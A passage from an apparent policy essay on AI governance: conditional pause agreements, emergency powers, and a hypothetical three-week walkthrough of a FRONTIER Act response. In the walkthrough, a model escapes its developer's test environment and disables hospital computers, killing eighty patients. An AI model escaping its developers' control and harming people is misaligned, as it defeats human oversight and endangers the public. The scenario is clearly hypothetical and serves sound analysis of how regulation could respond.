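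A conditional commitment settles in advance what a company or government will do if something happens. Safety frameworks, for example, commit a company to act if its AI develops a dangerous ability, but the company usually decides whether that has happened. The condition can also be what others do. The Montreal Protocol took effect only once at least 11 countries, responsible for two-thirds of the world's use of the gases it controlled, had joined. A pause agreement could similarly require each developer to stop at a certain threshold, but only if all the leading developers had signed and inspectors could check them. A company that signed would not have to stop if its rivals refused to sign. Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, and such an agreement would be one way to create it. OpenAI's clause about its rivals is also conditional, but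 it allows the company to do less when they do less.

Emergency powers are the most dangerous thing to prepare, because a government may use them for other purposes. Expiry dates offer limited protection. Congress set 16 provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent. It would be safer to combine an expiry date with quick court review, a narrow definition of the emergency and a duty to publish the evidence.

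Such powers save time when regulators use them well. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. The US aviation regulator grounded the model three days later, after most other countries had done so, and needed no new law to do it. It lifted the order 20 months later, once Boeing had changed the design.

### Three weeks under the FRONTIER Act

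Suppose Congress passes the July version of FRONTIER on 1 February 2027. In March 2028 a model escapes from its developer's test environment and disables computers in hospitals across several states, and eighty patients die.

For the first few days the hospitals suspect ordinary criminals. Then the developer finds the model's activity in its own logs. The incident counts as a critical safety incident because it involves both a loss of control and a catastrophic harm, so the company must report it to the government. The company should already have a plan to follow, because the law required it to publish one for such incidents. State attorneys general who have asked for these reports can receive them too.

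By the end of the first week, the Commerce Secretary has to decide whether to act. According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as present or impending, so the deaths alone would not be enough to justify an order. If copies of the model are still running, the risk is easy to show. If the developer has shut them all down, the Secretary must show that the same thing could happen again. Disobeying an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million and criminal charges, according to PolicyRisk, which also summarises bills. A company in the bill's top category has had revenue of at least $5 billion over three years, so the penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue, and the threat of prosecution would probably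 matter more.

In the second week, officials read the verifier's last report. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved proves unsafe, unless it identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. Verifiers therefore have a strong reason to report faults in writing, and investigators may find that somebody described the weakness months earlier. The reports on other companies would show whether their models were tested in the same way. Officials could then restrict two or three models instead of all of them.

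By the third week, politicians want to do much more, such as banning AI from hospitals or blaming China. The bill would limit some of this, since an order must concern a frontier model and a defined kind of catastrophe. A crash in AI companies' shares would not count as damage, because the bill's definition of property excludes the value of equity. But the bill also excludes risks from the federal government's own lawful activity, so the Secretary might have no power to act if the model had escaped from a military project. And if the developer had published the weights, an order could stop the company but not the people who had already downloaded them.

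Now suppose Congress passes the same bill only after the hospital disaster. The department would then have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. In the first three weeks, the Secretary could at most issue an emergency order, and would have no verifier's report to show which models it should cover.
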